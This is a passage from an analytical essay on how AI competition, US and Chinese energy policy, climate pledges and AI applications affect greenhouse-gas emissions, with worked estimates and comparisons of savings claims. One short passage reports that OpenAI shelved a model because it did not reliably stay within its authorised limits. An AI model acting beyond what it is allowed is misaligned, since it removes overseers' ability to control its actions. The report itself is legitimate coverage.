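Keeping a coal plant open raises emissions only if the plant runs. Storrow (2026), in *3 coal turbines ordered to stay open by DOE have not run*, found that one turbine at each of three plants, including Schahfer in Indiana, generated nothing in January 2026. The Department of Energy reported in *Trump Administration Keeps Indiana Coal Plants Open* (2026) that Schahfer generated over 285 megawatts every day from 23 January to 1 February. Both reports can be true because Schahfer has two coal units.

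If all 4.4 GW ran at half capacity and emitted 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, the plants would emit about 17 million tonnes a year. If they replaced efficient gas plants, the net increase would be a little under 10 million tonnes. That is noticeable compared with the 25.7 million tonnes that the Harvard team attributed to 403 large data centres. However, the department justifies the orders by the risk of blackouts, and AI is only one reason electricity demand is rising.

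The AI Action Plan is more closely linked to the race. In it, the White House proposes exempting data centres from some environmental reviews and preventing the "premature decommissioning" of power plants, and promises to reject "radical climate dogma", Utility Dive reports. The White House also wants to use existing backup generators to support the grid. In May 2026 the Energy Department briefly allowed the grid operator PJM to use generators at data centres for this purpose.

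AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends cutting federal rules that hinder AI and withholding some AI funds from US states with burdensome regulations. It also recommends removing references to climate change from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. But it supports research into how AI systems work and how to control them, as well as better methods of testing them. The administration mainly relaxed legal limits on companies rather than giving up on safety research.

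Some American measures are hard to explain by the race with China, because a government that wanted only to win it would have welcomed more electricity. On the day the plan appeared, the Energy Department cancelled a loan guarantee for the Grain Belt Express, a large transmission line in the Midwest, according to S&P Global. The line would carry renewable power from the Great Plains to eastern cities. On his first day in office, Trump had also told agencies to stop approving wind projects. A federal judge overturned that order in December 2025, according to Heatmap's *Trump's Executive Order Banning Wind Ruled Illegal*. Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group, told E&E News that the administration was "creating scarcity".

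### The permitting law

The strongest case for AI changing American energy law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Congress had failed for years to agree on faster permits for energy projects. In November 2025 the law firm Thompson Coburn argued in *Data Centers A Driving Force Behind Bipartisan Permitting Reform* that data centres might end the deadlock, because lawmakers in both parties believed that AI would determine the country's competitiveness and security.

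The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that Trump signed it two days later. The bill sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and a 150-day limit for filing many legal challenges, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for the grid infrastructure they need.

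By the time the permitting bill passed, anger about data centres and electricity prices had helped Democrats win the midterm elections, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). AI therefore influenced the law both because legislators wanted the country to lead in it and because they wanted to control the problems it caused.

The law could raise or lower emissions, since it speeds up solar farms and transmission lines as well as pipelines and gas plants. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, expects the added pollution from fossil fuels to outweigh the benefits for renewables. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who has long campaigned on climate change and helped to write the bill, called it "the floor, not the ceiling" of his party's ambitions. The law also prevents future administrations from revoking permits that earlier ones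 granted, which protects both wind farms and pipelines from presidents who oppose them.

### What China has done

China builds much more of almost every kind of power capacity than the United States does. The figures below come from China's National Energy Administration and the US Energy Information Administration. The US totals leave out small rooftop solar panels.

| New capacity | 2024 | 2025 |
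|---|---|---|
| China, solar | about 277 GW | about 315 GW |
| China, wind | about 80 GW | about 119 GW |
| United States, all large plants and batteries | about 49 GW | about 53 GW |

If the solar capacity China added in 2025 runs at an average of 13 per cent of its maximum and the wind capacity at 23 per cent, they will generate about 600 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. But China's total electricity use grows by about 500 TWh a year, so most of the new supply goes to users other than data centres.

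China's government has approved at least ten nuclear reactors every year since 2022, while the United States has completed only two since 2017. China also keeps building coal plants, and it started construction on about 94 GW of them in 2024, according to Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. Officials present many of these plants as backup for wind and solar, but owners who have paid for a coal plant have a reason to run it.

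The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (January 2025) noted that China was adding generating capacity quickly, but that most of its data centres ran on coal. About 65 per cent of the data centres were in the eastern provinces, near the industries they serve, while much of the best land for wind and solar is in the west and north.

China is trying to close that gap by requiring new data centres in its national computing hubs to get at least 80 per cent of their electricity from green sources. Operators can meet the target with certificates, which raises the same doubts about timing and additionality as American clean-power contracts. The IEA projects that coal will supply about half the electricity for AI in China in 2030, which suggests that the rule won't soon move all the country's data centres to green power.

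China was already the world's largest builder of solar panels, wind farms and coal plants before the AI boom, because it wanted cleaner air, new export industries and less dependence on imported oil and gas. Rivalry over AI therefore did not cause most of this construction. China's rapid growth in clean power now gives it an advantage in AI, much as in the second table, but it has not given up coal.

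### Moving data centres to the Gulf

Companies can also build data centers where electricity is easier to get. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Its backers expect to power it with nuclear, solar and gas. Saudi Arabia also plans several gigawatts of capacity. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both have cheap gas, strong sunshine, money to invest and governments that can approve projects quickly.

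At a load factor of 80 per cent, a 5 GW campus that ran entirely on efficient gas plants would emit about 14 million tonnes a year. But the Emirates are building one of the world's largest solar and battery projects. It will have 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of storage, and is designed to deliver 1 GW around the clock. If projects like this power the new campuses, moving computing to the Gulf could reduce emissions.

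The race argument is stronger because data centres can move. A country that limits them may lose them and still suffer the warming they cause. Something similar happened after Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019, when many developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia. Singapore generates almost all of its electricity from gas, while Malaysia gets around two-fifths from coal, so the move probably raised the emissions from the same amount of computing.

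The White House wants to export American AI to allies and partners and to limit Chinese influence. This rivalry gives it another reason to approve large data centers in the Gulf before Chinese suppliers can offer an alternative. The drawback for safety is that more governments gain physical control over powerful computers. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026 also showed that cheap energy does not make a region secure.

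### The case against slowing AI alone

Companies use the race argument too. Anthropic, an American AI company, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the first table's terms, a company that expects its rivals to relax their limits will not keep its own. Trump, who wants the United States to win the race, said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

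Yet the same month brought evidence that a company in a race will sometimes slow down alone. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), described how OpenAI gave up a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI may have judged that an accident would harm it more than a delay, as in the version of the game where the harm is 7.

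*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the whole industry in three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Working with evaluators does little to slow a company down. The other two steps require rivals to act together, which will be difficult if the race argument is right.

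After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. Neither country agreed to slow AI development. The talks could still help, because cooperation in a repeated game depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. But states will find it harder to check promises about AI than promises about coal, because a satellite can photograph a new power station but can't show whether a company skipped a safety test.

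### AI at the UN climate talks

The annual UN climate conferences, known as COPs, have only recently begun to discuss AI's environmental effects. At COP29 in 2024, more than 1,000 governments, companies and other organisations backed a declaration on digital technology that mentioned emissions from data centres and AI, according to IT-Online's *COP29* (2024). A year later, *At COP30 in Brazil, Tech's Role in the Climate Crisis* (Martins, 2025) called the technology industry's contribution to emissions "a mere footnote" at the conference, although panels promoting AI as a climate solution were common. Part of the difficulty was that, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, countries do not report the technology sector's emissions separately.

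COP31 in Antalya gave the subject its own document. The Antalya AI Pledge covers four areas, which WAM's *COP31's Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence's climate footprint* (2026) lists:

- cleaner power and more efficient infrastructure for AI;
- responsible design and purchasing, including the reuse of hardware;
- measuring and reporting AI's environmental effects;
- money and technical support for climate uses of AI, especially in poorer countries.

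The text describes these aims as "voluntary and non-prescriptive", according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). Companies and other non-state signatories must choose at least one commitment. Signatories are invited to review progress at each COP until 2030, but there is no penalty for failure. Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, said in Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) that the pledge "lacks the accountability mechanisms" to change what countries and companies do.

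Few governments signed the COP31 AI pledge. The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026) counted 90 endorsements at the launch, nine of them from countries. By the end of the conference, Discover Magazine listed 11 governments, including Germany, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey, but not the United States or China. Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. World Journal's *COP31／氣候承諾…永續能源驅動AI 僅7國簽署* reported Alibaba's statement that 73.6 per cent of the electricity in its own data centres was clean in 2026. The article also identified two other Chinese signatories, the appliance maker Gree and an AI institute in Shanghai.

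The race is a weak explanation for this poor turnout, because a pledge without obligations does not slow its signatories down. The United States was absent from the talks because Trump had withdrawn it from the UN climate process. The Chinese government did not join, but Chinese companies did, which suggests that signing did not look like a serious handicap. A binding pledge would be a much better test of whether the race keeps states from joining.

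### Common cause or part of a loop

Rivalry between states adds to the risks from both AI and climate change, but easing it would do more for AI safety than for the climate. Rivalry gives governments and companies a direct reason to cut back on AI regulation and testing, while its effect on emissions depends on which power source is fastest to bring online and on what governments already wanted to do. If the United States and China settled their differences over AI, companies would have less reason to rush, but Trump would probably still support coal and China would still build both solar farms and coal plants.

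Rivalry and AI development also reinforce each other. More capable systems make leadership in AI more valuable, which intensifies the rivalry and leads states to develop AI faster. This produces extra emissions, but climate change would be part of the loop only if the added warming increased the rivalry, and none of the policies described here was a response to climate damage.

If that missing link exists, the loop between AI and rivalry could amplify its effect, even if the link is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI and rivalry loop has a gain of 0.3 and a loop through the climate has a gain of 0.02. Alone, the climate loop would add about 2 per cent to an initial increase in AI build-out. When both loops operate, their gains add up, so including the climate loop raises the total response from 1.43 to 1.47 times the initial increase, a difference of about 4 per cent of that increase.

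## What AI applications do to emissions

The uses of AI could affect emissions more than the data centres that run it. Technology companies and some researchers expect these uses to cut emissions by several times what data centres emit. A few field trials have measured savings. Other estimates come from models of how much existing uses would save if many more people adopted them. The weakest support for the expectation is the hope that AI will discover better materials, batteries or reactors.

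### How to measure a saving

A saving is a comparison with something that did not happen:

saving = emissions without the AI − emissions with it − emissions from running it

Researchers have to estimate the first term because nobody can observe it. Comparing a building's energy use with last year's is a weak method, because the weather and the tenants may have changed. A better method is to switch the AI on for randomly chosen days or flights and leave it off for the others, so that other influences affect both groups about equally.

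Google claimed in its 2025 environmental report that Solar API, a tool that uses AI to map roofs suitable for solar panels, helped customers avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes emitted by running it. But Joshi (2026) points out in *The AI Climate Hoax* that, according to the report's footnotes, this figure includes all the emissions the panels avoided, even those from panels that people would have installed anyway. If the tool was the reason for one installation in fifty, for example, it saved 120,000 tonnes rather than 6 million, which is still 120 times what it emitted.

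### Savings in field trials

One of the best trials concerns contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and trap heat. Google researchers and American Airlines randomly assigned flights to two groups. In one group, pilots changed altitude to avoid air where a physics model and a machine-learning model predicted contrails. Satellite images showed 64 per cent fewer contrails in this group, though the adjusted flights burned 2 per cent more fuel (Sonabend and colleagues, *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation*, 2024). If avoidance had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about once in thirty trials. The researchers counted visible contrails rather than measuring the heat they trapped, and the reduction can't be attributed to AI alone because the pilots also relied on the physics model.

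In 2016, DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40 per cent. This reduced the building's total energy overhead, which includes other losses, by 15 per cent. Google's data centres then had an average power usage effectiveness of about 1.12, meaning that overhead used about 12 per cent as much energy as the computing equipment. At that average, the saving would be less than 2 per cent of the electricity entering the building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes smaller cooling savings at two commercial sites, where a system that learns by trial and error ran the cooling equipment with about 9 and 13 per cent less energy than the existing controls.

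Most published results for power grids measure something other than emissions. Spencer and Singh describe a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15 per cent more accurate than the previous industry standard and has reduced curtailment, the waste of wind or solar power that the grid cannot use. In eight European countries, an AI system controls 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings and can cut demand by 2 GW when the grid is short of power. Neither result includes a figure for emissions in tonnes.

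DeepMind also found that better forecasts raised the financial value of wind power by as much as 20 per cent, according to the IEA. Wind farm operators who can commit to their output in advance get a better price, but their turbines don't generate any more electricity. Emissions fall only if grid operators respond by running fewer fossil-fuel plants on standby or by wasting less wind power through curtailment. The IEA estimates that reducing average curtailment worldwide by one percentage point in 2035 would avoid about 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about two-thirds of what all data centres emit today.

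### How Stern and colleagues reach 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles by 2035. These three sectors emitted 27.2 billion tonnes in 2023, about half the world's total.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Saving, billion tonnes a year |
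|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more of their capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy, ambitious case | Alternative proteins reach 18–33% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–1.6 |
| Meat and dairy, highly ambitious case | Alternative proteins reach 27–50% | 1.7–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | More car sharing, cheaper electric cars and better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

The lowest total, 3.2 billion tonnes, uses the low end of the ambitious food case, and the highest, 5.4 billion, uses the high end of the highly ambitious one. Food accounts for 2.1 billion tonnes of the 2.2 billion difference. The range therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how many people will give up meat and milk, and little of the uncertainty in the other two sectors.

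To estimate market shares, Stern and colleagues rate each clean technology from −2 to 2 on how affordable, attractive and easy to get it is. They weight the ratings, add them up and convert the total into a market share using an S-shaped curve based on how similar technologies spread in the past. They do this for 2035 with and without AI, and use the difference in market share to estimate how much AI would reduce emissions.

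Suppose attractiveness has a weight of 0.5, affordability 0.3 and access 0.2. A plant-based burger that scores 0, −1 and 1 on these has a weighted total of −0.1. If AI finds a protein with a better texture and the attractiveness score rises to 1, the total becomes 0.4. On the steep part of the curve, that could double the burger's market share. The method can estimate the effect of a better burger, but it assumes that AI will produce one.

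For food, the highly ambitious case rests on the bold assumption that AI will make alternative proteins as cheap as meat and dairy in every category within about ten years. Plant-based meat makes up only about 1 per cent of American retail meat sales, and its sales have been falling.

The power estimate also looks high. At the IEA's rate of 120 million tonnes per percentage point, saving 1.8 billion tonnes through lower curtailment alone would require a cut of 15 percentage points, which is more than most countries curtail. AI can raise output in other ways, such as by predicting breakdowns, but the available wind still limits how much turbines can generate. The two estimates use different scenarios, so the comparison is only rough.

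Stern and colleagues expect data centres to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year to emissions by 2035. The range comes from three scenarios for AI's growth and three for the carbon intensity of electricity. They assume that data centres use average grid power, and they ignore clean-power contracts. The IEA's main projection, about 0.35 billion tonnes, is below this range.

Their conclusion that the savings outweigh the added emissions depends on the assumptions about food and power. If AI raised wind and solar output by 5 per cent instead of 20, and the saving shrank in proportion, the power sector would save 0.45 billion tonnes. If there were also no saving from food, the total saving would be about 1 billion tonnes, in the middle of the range for data centre emissions.

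The study omits uses of AI that raise emissions, as well as any extra consumption caused by efficiency. It also leaves out savings in other sectors and any help AI gives to investors and policymakers, so the total could be too low. Stern and colleagues present the total as a potential saving, which is not directly comparable with emissions from data centres that companies are already building.

### The IEA's lower estimate and the barriers to it

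The IEA also models existing uses, but its total is less than half as large. IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the saving at 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 5 per cent of that year's energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The saving would be four times the emissions of data centres in the agency's main projection and three times those in its fastest-growth case.

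This result comes from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* explains that the case extends uses that already work somewhere to whole sectors. It assumes that companies overcome most of the barriers to adoption, but allows for regions that lack digital infrastructure. Typical assumptions are savings of around 10 per cent from better control of heating and cooling, and 5 to 10 per cent from better driving and routes. The first figure agrees well with the results of the trials at the two commercial sites.

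Some of the agency's other examples have weaker support. One is a claim that AI could avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction. Joshi traced it to a cost-estimating company's website, which gave no primary evidence. Another claim, that AI had cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5 per cent, came from a website that names no human authors. These examples may not have affected the total of 1.4 billion tonnes, but they suggest that the case studies behind it vary a lot in quality.

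Spencer and Singh estimated in 2026 that known uses of AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, including about 8 in industry. The total is 3 per cent of the roughly 450 exajoules that the world's final users consume now. For comparison, data centres may use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, which equals 3.4 exajoules. Spencer and Singh still call the saving small relative to total energy use, and say that AI can't replace ordinary efficiency policies.

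Both estimates depend on adoption that isn't happening yet. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" behind it and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. In a survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier. Their data are often fragmented, and security rules limit what they can share. Only about 43 per cent of the world's electricity meters and 10 to 15 per cent of its gas meters are smart meters, which can supply the data AI needs.

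Regulation is another obstacle because it gives many utilities little reason to use AI to get more out of existing power lines. These utilities earn an approved return on the money they invest in equipment, so a new line can be more profitable for them than software. The IEA estimates that AI could free up to 175 GW of capacity on existing lines.

Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow progress with the capacity of specialised AI data centres, which more than tripled in 18 months. Data centres can grow faster because a few rich companies can decide to build them, while emissions savings require thousands of utilities, factories and landlords to change how they work.

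### The claim of a 5 to 10 per cent cut by 2030

Google has promoted a much larger and earlier saving. Shortly before the UN climate talks in Dubai, Matias and Brandt (2023) wrote in *Accelerating climate action with AI*, a post on the company's blog, that AI "has the potential to mitigate 5-10% of global greenhouse gas emissions". Their source was a new report by Google and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (2023), which said only that AI could "unlock insights that could help mitigate" that share by 2030. BCG's summary, *How AI Can Speedup Climate Action*, says that Google commissioned and co-wrote the report.

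Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof* says that the figure predates the report, and that Joshi traced it through citations to a 2021 BCG analysis, which gave the firm's "experience with clients" as its basis. Companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions are probably not typical, and what worked for them may not work for farms, households or small firms. Google still used the figure in an April 2025 policy paper aimed at the European Union.

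Stern and colleagues convert the Google claim to 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year and note that it has not been peer-reviewed. Even the lower figure is almost twice the IEA's estimate and is supposed to be reached five years earlier. The Google figure covers all greenhouse gases, while the IEA's covers only carbon dioxide from energy, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A study for Microsoft by the accountancy firm PwC gave a lower figure of 1.5 to 4 per cent by 2030.

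### Joshi's review of 154 claims

Joshi, an energy analyst who has worked for renewable-energy companies, wanted to know what kind of AI is meant in claims that AI cuts emissions, and what evidence supports them. In September and October 2025 he reviewed eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the study by Stern and colleagues, four Microsoft publications and Google's environmental report. He found 154 separate claims.

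| Strongest evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic work | 26% |
| Company websites and reports | 29% |
| Media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Joshi also sorted the claims by type of AI. All but four concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as forecasting and image recognition. The other four came from a 2023 Microsoft publication and concerned consumer generative AI, general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. One was that a programming assistant made developers faster, which is not a measured cut in emissions. He found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a large, verifiable cut.

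Generative AI is responsible for most of the growth in AI's electricity use. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. If the emissions savings come from traditional AI and most of AI's own emissions come from generative AI, society could have the savings without most of the emissions.

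Some of the benefits of specialist AI depend on earlier spending on generative AI. Spencer and Singh point out that techniques developed for chatbots and image generators have improved models that predict the properties of materials, and that engineers increasingly use large language models to work with technical data. But specialist models are often far smaller than generative ones, and training a typical biological model takes a small fraction of the computing that a leading language model needs.

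The review has other limits. Joshi chose the sources for their prominence, and half of them came from one company. He did not examine the models behind the global estimates. A claim without a citation may still be true, and an academic paper may describe a laboratory test that nobody has repeated in a real factory. He also counted narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional. Stern and colleagues claimed that AI could close 36 per cent of the gap between expected emissions in their three sectors and those on an ambitious path, which Joshi misreports as a 36 per cent cut in global emissions.

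Joshi says six organisations supported the work, including Friends of the Earth US and Beyond Fossil Fuels. These organisations campaign against some of the companies it criticises. But he has published his data, whereas the data behind the estimate by Stern and colleagues are not openly available. His finding about chatbots is more persuasive than a search of eight documents might suggest, because Microsoft and Google had a strong incentive to mention any good example they had.

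### Materials, batteries and fusion

Hopes that AI will cut emissions by very large amounts depend on new discoveries. The IEA finds that energy technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took over 30 years on average to get from invention to a first commercial product, and another 20 to reach a mass market. If AI halved both periods, an invention made in 2026 would first go on sale around 2041 and reach a mass market around 2051.

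AI has greatly sped up the search for candidate materials. According to Stern and colleagues, DeepMind's GNoME tool has predicted more than 2 million crystal structures, over 45 times the number known before. But predicting a crystal doesn't show that anyone can make or use it. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

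Work on batteries has got a little further. Spencer and Singh describe an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations. One candidate could cut the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent. The researchers made the material and tested it in prototypes, but a commercial battery must also last for years and be cheap to manufacture. AI may help more with manufacturing, because a large battery factory can generate 10 billion data points a day, which software can search for faults.

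DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed in 2022 that AI could control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. In 2024, a team led from Princeton used AI to predict one kind of plasma instability 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it. These are advances in control, but no fusion reactor yet supplies electricity to a grid, so they have not displaced any fossil fuel.

AI is closer to producing practical results in mining. KoBold Metals, an American company, uses it to decide where to drill at Mingomba in Zambia, one of the largest undeveloped copper deposits in the world. The deposit holds about 9 million tonnes of copper, many times what data centres may need in a year. AI has made it easier to develop, but geologists discovered it in the 1970s, and KoBold's work in 2024 confirmed the conclusions of an earlier study.

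### Oil and gas

Oil companies use similar tools and began early. They owned 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024. Chevron can now build a geological model of an oil reservoir in hours instead of months, according to the IEA. Better models help companies drill fewer dry wells. The IEA estimates that widespread use of AI could cut the cost of new deepwater oil projects by up to 10 per cent.

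A typical project of this kind has 25 million barrels and costs about $25 a barrel to develop and run, so a 10 per cent saving is worth around $60 million. That could make a marginal field profitable. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the field's oil would emit about 11 million tonnes in total. The net increase is smaller, because extra oil lowers the price and leads other producers to pump less:

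share of the extra oil that adds to consumption = *d*/(*d* + *s*)

When the price falls by 1 per cent, consumption rises by *d* per cent and other producers cut their output by *s* per cent. If both are 0.3, half of the oil replaces other producers' oil and the net increase is about 5 million tonnes.

Companies have occasionally said how much extra oil they expect. In 2019 Microsoft forecast that its technology, including cloud computing and sensors as well as AI, could help ExxonMobil raise production in Texas and New Mexico by as much as 50,000 barrels a day. If all of that were crude oil, burning it would emit nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, not counting any cuts in output by other producers.

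The effect on the whole market could be larger. Burning oil emits roughly 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If AI made oil 5 per cent cheaper and consumption rose by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price, emissions would grow by about 180 million tonnes a year, as much as all data centres emit today. A 5 per cent fall is probably a lot to expect, because many existing oil facilities lack the equipment to use AI, and production costs are only one influence on prices.

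AI can also reduce the industry's emissions by detecting leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The IEA estimates that continuously monitoring sites that inspectors now visit only occasionally would prevent almost 2 million tonnes of methane emissions a year, equivalent to 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On the same assumptions about demand, an oil price drop of less than 2 per cent would cancel that benefit.

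### Rebound

Rebound, the extra use that greater efficiency encourages, could also cancel some of the modelled savings. Economists measure it as the share of the expected saving that disappears:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose self-driving cars use 10 per cent less fuel per kilometre. If people travel as much as before, fuel use falls from 100 to 90. If they travel 6 per cent further because they can work or sleep on the way, fuel use falls only to 95.4, a rebound of 54 per cent. If they travel 15 per cent further, perhaps because some have given up the train, fuel use rises to 103.5, a rebound of 135 per cent, and the efficient cars have increased emissions.

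William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply his idea to AI. They argue that more efficient chips and models will not necessarily reduce AI's total use of resources, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. They also argue that studies of AI's direct emissions miss wider changes in behaviour and markets. Data-centre electricity use has grown steeply despite a tenfold yearly fall in energy per task, which fits their argument. But their paper is mainly conceptual and doesn't estimate the rebound from using AI in cars, buildings or factories.

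Rebound probably varies a lot between uses. A factory that saves fuel may lower its prices and sell more, but people in an office that needs less energy to stay at 21 °C have little reason to heat it to 25 °C. Savings from building controls are therefore more dependable than those from self-driving cars. People may also spend the money they save on other things that cause emissions, which is part of AI's effect on economic growth.

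### Disinformation and attacks on energy systems

AI could also raise emissions by weakening support for climate policy. Campaigners against climate policy already use it to write misleading articles, according to Joshi, and it makes such material very cheap to produce. If disinformation caused a two-year delay to a policy that would cut emissions by 100 million tonnes a year, it would add 200 million tonnes. But it is hard to show that such material changes laws, and it would be difficult to prove that AI was decisive because opposition to climate policy has many older causes.

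AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot had instructions to argue against the theory, and one instructed to argue for it might also be persuasive. The direction of AI's effect on climate opinion therefore depends on who uses it and how many people they reach.

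The IEA warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier and more powerful, and that energy systems become more vulnerable as they become more digital. Even without modern AI, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015.

Some of the uses that save energy add to this danger. An attacker who took over the system that controls 1.5 million devices in European buildings could switch up to 2 GW of demand on or off at once. Grid operators in continental Europe keep about 3 GW of fast reserves, so they could probably cope, but not if such systems grew tenfold without better security. A blackout has little direct effect on annual emissions, but it would do more harm to the climate if utilities and households then refused to connect their equipment, because that would block many of the savings in the IEA's estimate.

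### Comparing the sizes

The main figures are easier to compare side by side. A minus sign means lower emissions.

| Effect | Million tonnes a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues' three sectors, 2035 | −3,200 to −5,400 | Model with ambitious adoption |
| IEA's Widespread Adoption Case, 2035 | −1,400 | Model with most barriers removed |
| One percentage point less curtailment, 2035 | −120 | IEA estimate |
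| Continuous monitoring for methane leaks | −60 | IEA estimate |
| Oil 5% cheaper | +180 | Illustrative calculation |
| All data centres, 2035 | +350 | IEA projection |

The IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes is the more credible of the two large estimates of savings, because it relies on existing uses of AI and does not require half the world's meat and dairy to come from new sources. But it leaves out rebound. If companies and households achieved half of the savings and rebound cancelled half of that, 350 million tonnes would remain, the same amount the agency expects data centres to emit. With slower adoption or cheaper oil, AI and data centres together would raise emissions. The net effect in 2035 could therefore be an increase or a decrease, and is probably no more than a few per cent of global emissions.

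A feedback loop depends on the effect of building more data centres, so a saving counts only if it would not have happened without them. Most of the proven uses run on small models that need little computing, and regulation and a lack of skills are holding them back more than a shortage of chips. Doubling the number of AI data centres would roughly double their emissions on the same grid, but it would do little to help a utility that has no staff to install the software.

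## What faster economic growth from AI would do to the climate

AI could also change emissions by making the whole economy larger. Data centres cause about 0.5 per cent of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). If AI made the world economy 0.5 per cent larger, and the extra goods and services caused average emissions, that growth would add about as much carbon dioxide as data centres emit now. Many forecasts of AI's effect on output are several times that size.

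### Growth and carbon intensity

The emissions of a whole economy can be split into two factors:

emissions = output × carbon intensity

If output grows by *g* a year and carbon intensity falls by *d*, emissions are multiplied each year by (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*). *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) cites a fall in the world economy's carbon intensity of about 1.8 per cent a year between 2015 and 2021, and an IEA projection of about 1 per cent a year up to 2050 under current policies. The table shows emissions after 25 years at two rates of growth, starting from 100.

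| Yearly fall in carbon intensity | Output grows 2% a year | Output grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (projection) | 128 | 207 |
| 1.8% (recent past) | 104 | 169 |
| 4% (hypothetical) | 59 | 96 |

If carbon intensity keeps falling at its recent rate, emissions stay almost flat with 2 per cent economic growth but rise by more than two-thirds with 4 per cent growth. Carbon intensity would have to fall by 2 per cent a year in the slower economy, and 3.8 per cent in the faster one, to hold emissions level.

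Faster growth may make an economy's carbon intensity fall faster, because the economy replaces its vehicles and power stations sooner and has more money for research. The kind of growth matters too, because producing another billion dollars of software takes much less energy than producing another billion dollars of steel.

### How the DICE-AI model works

Ye and colleagues added AI to DICE, a well-known integrated assessment model. DICE treats the world as a single economy run by an imaginary planner, who divides each period's output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The planner aims to make people as well off as possible over time. Emissions cause warming, which destroys part of later output, including some of the return on AI investment.

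In the new version, DICE-AI, the planner can also invest in a separate AI sector with its own capital and workers. This sector speeds up growth in two ways. It automates tasks, which raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and it helps with research, which raises productivity:

productivity growth = growth without extra AI + θ × extra AI output × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of productivity, θ is the strength of AI's effect, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As productivity rises, it takes more AI to achieve the same growth.

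Emissions depend on the value of the economy's capital:

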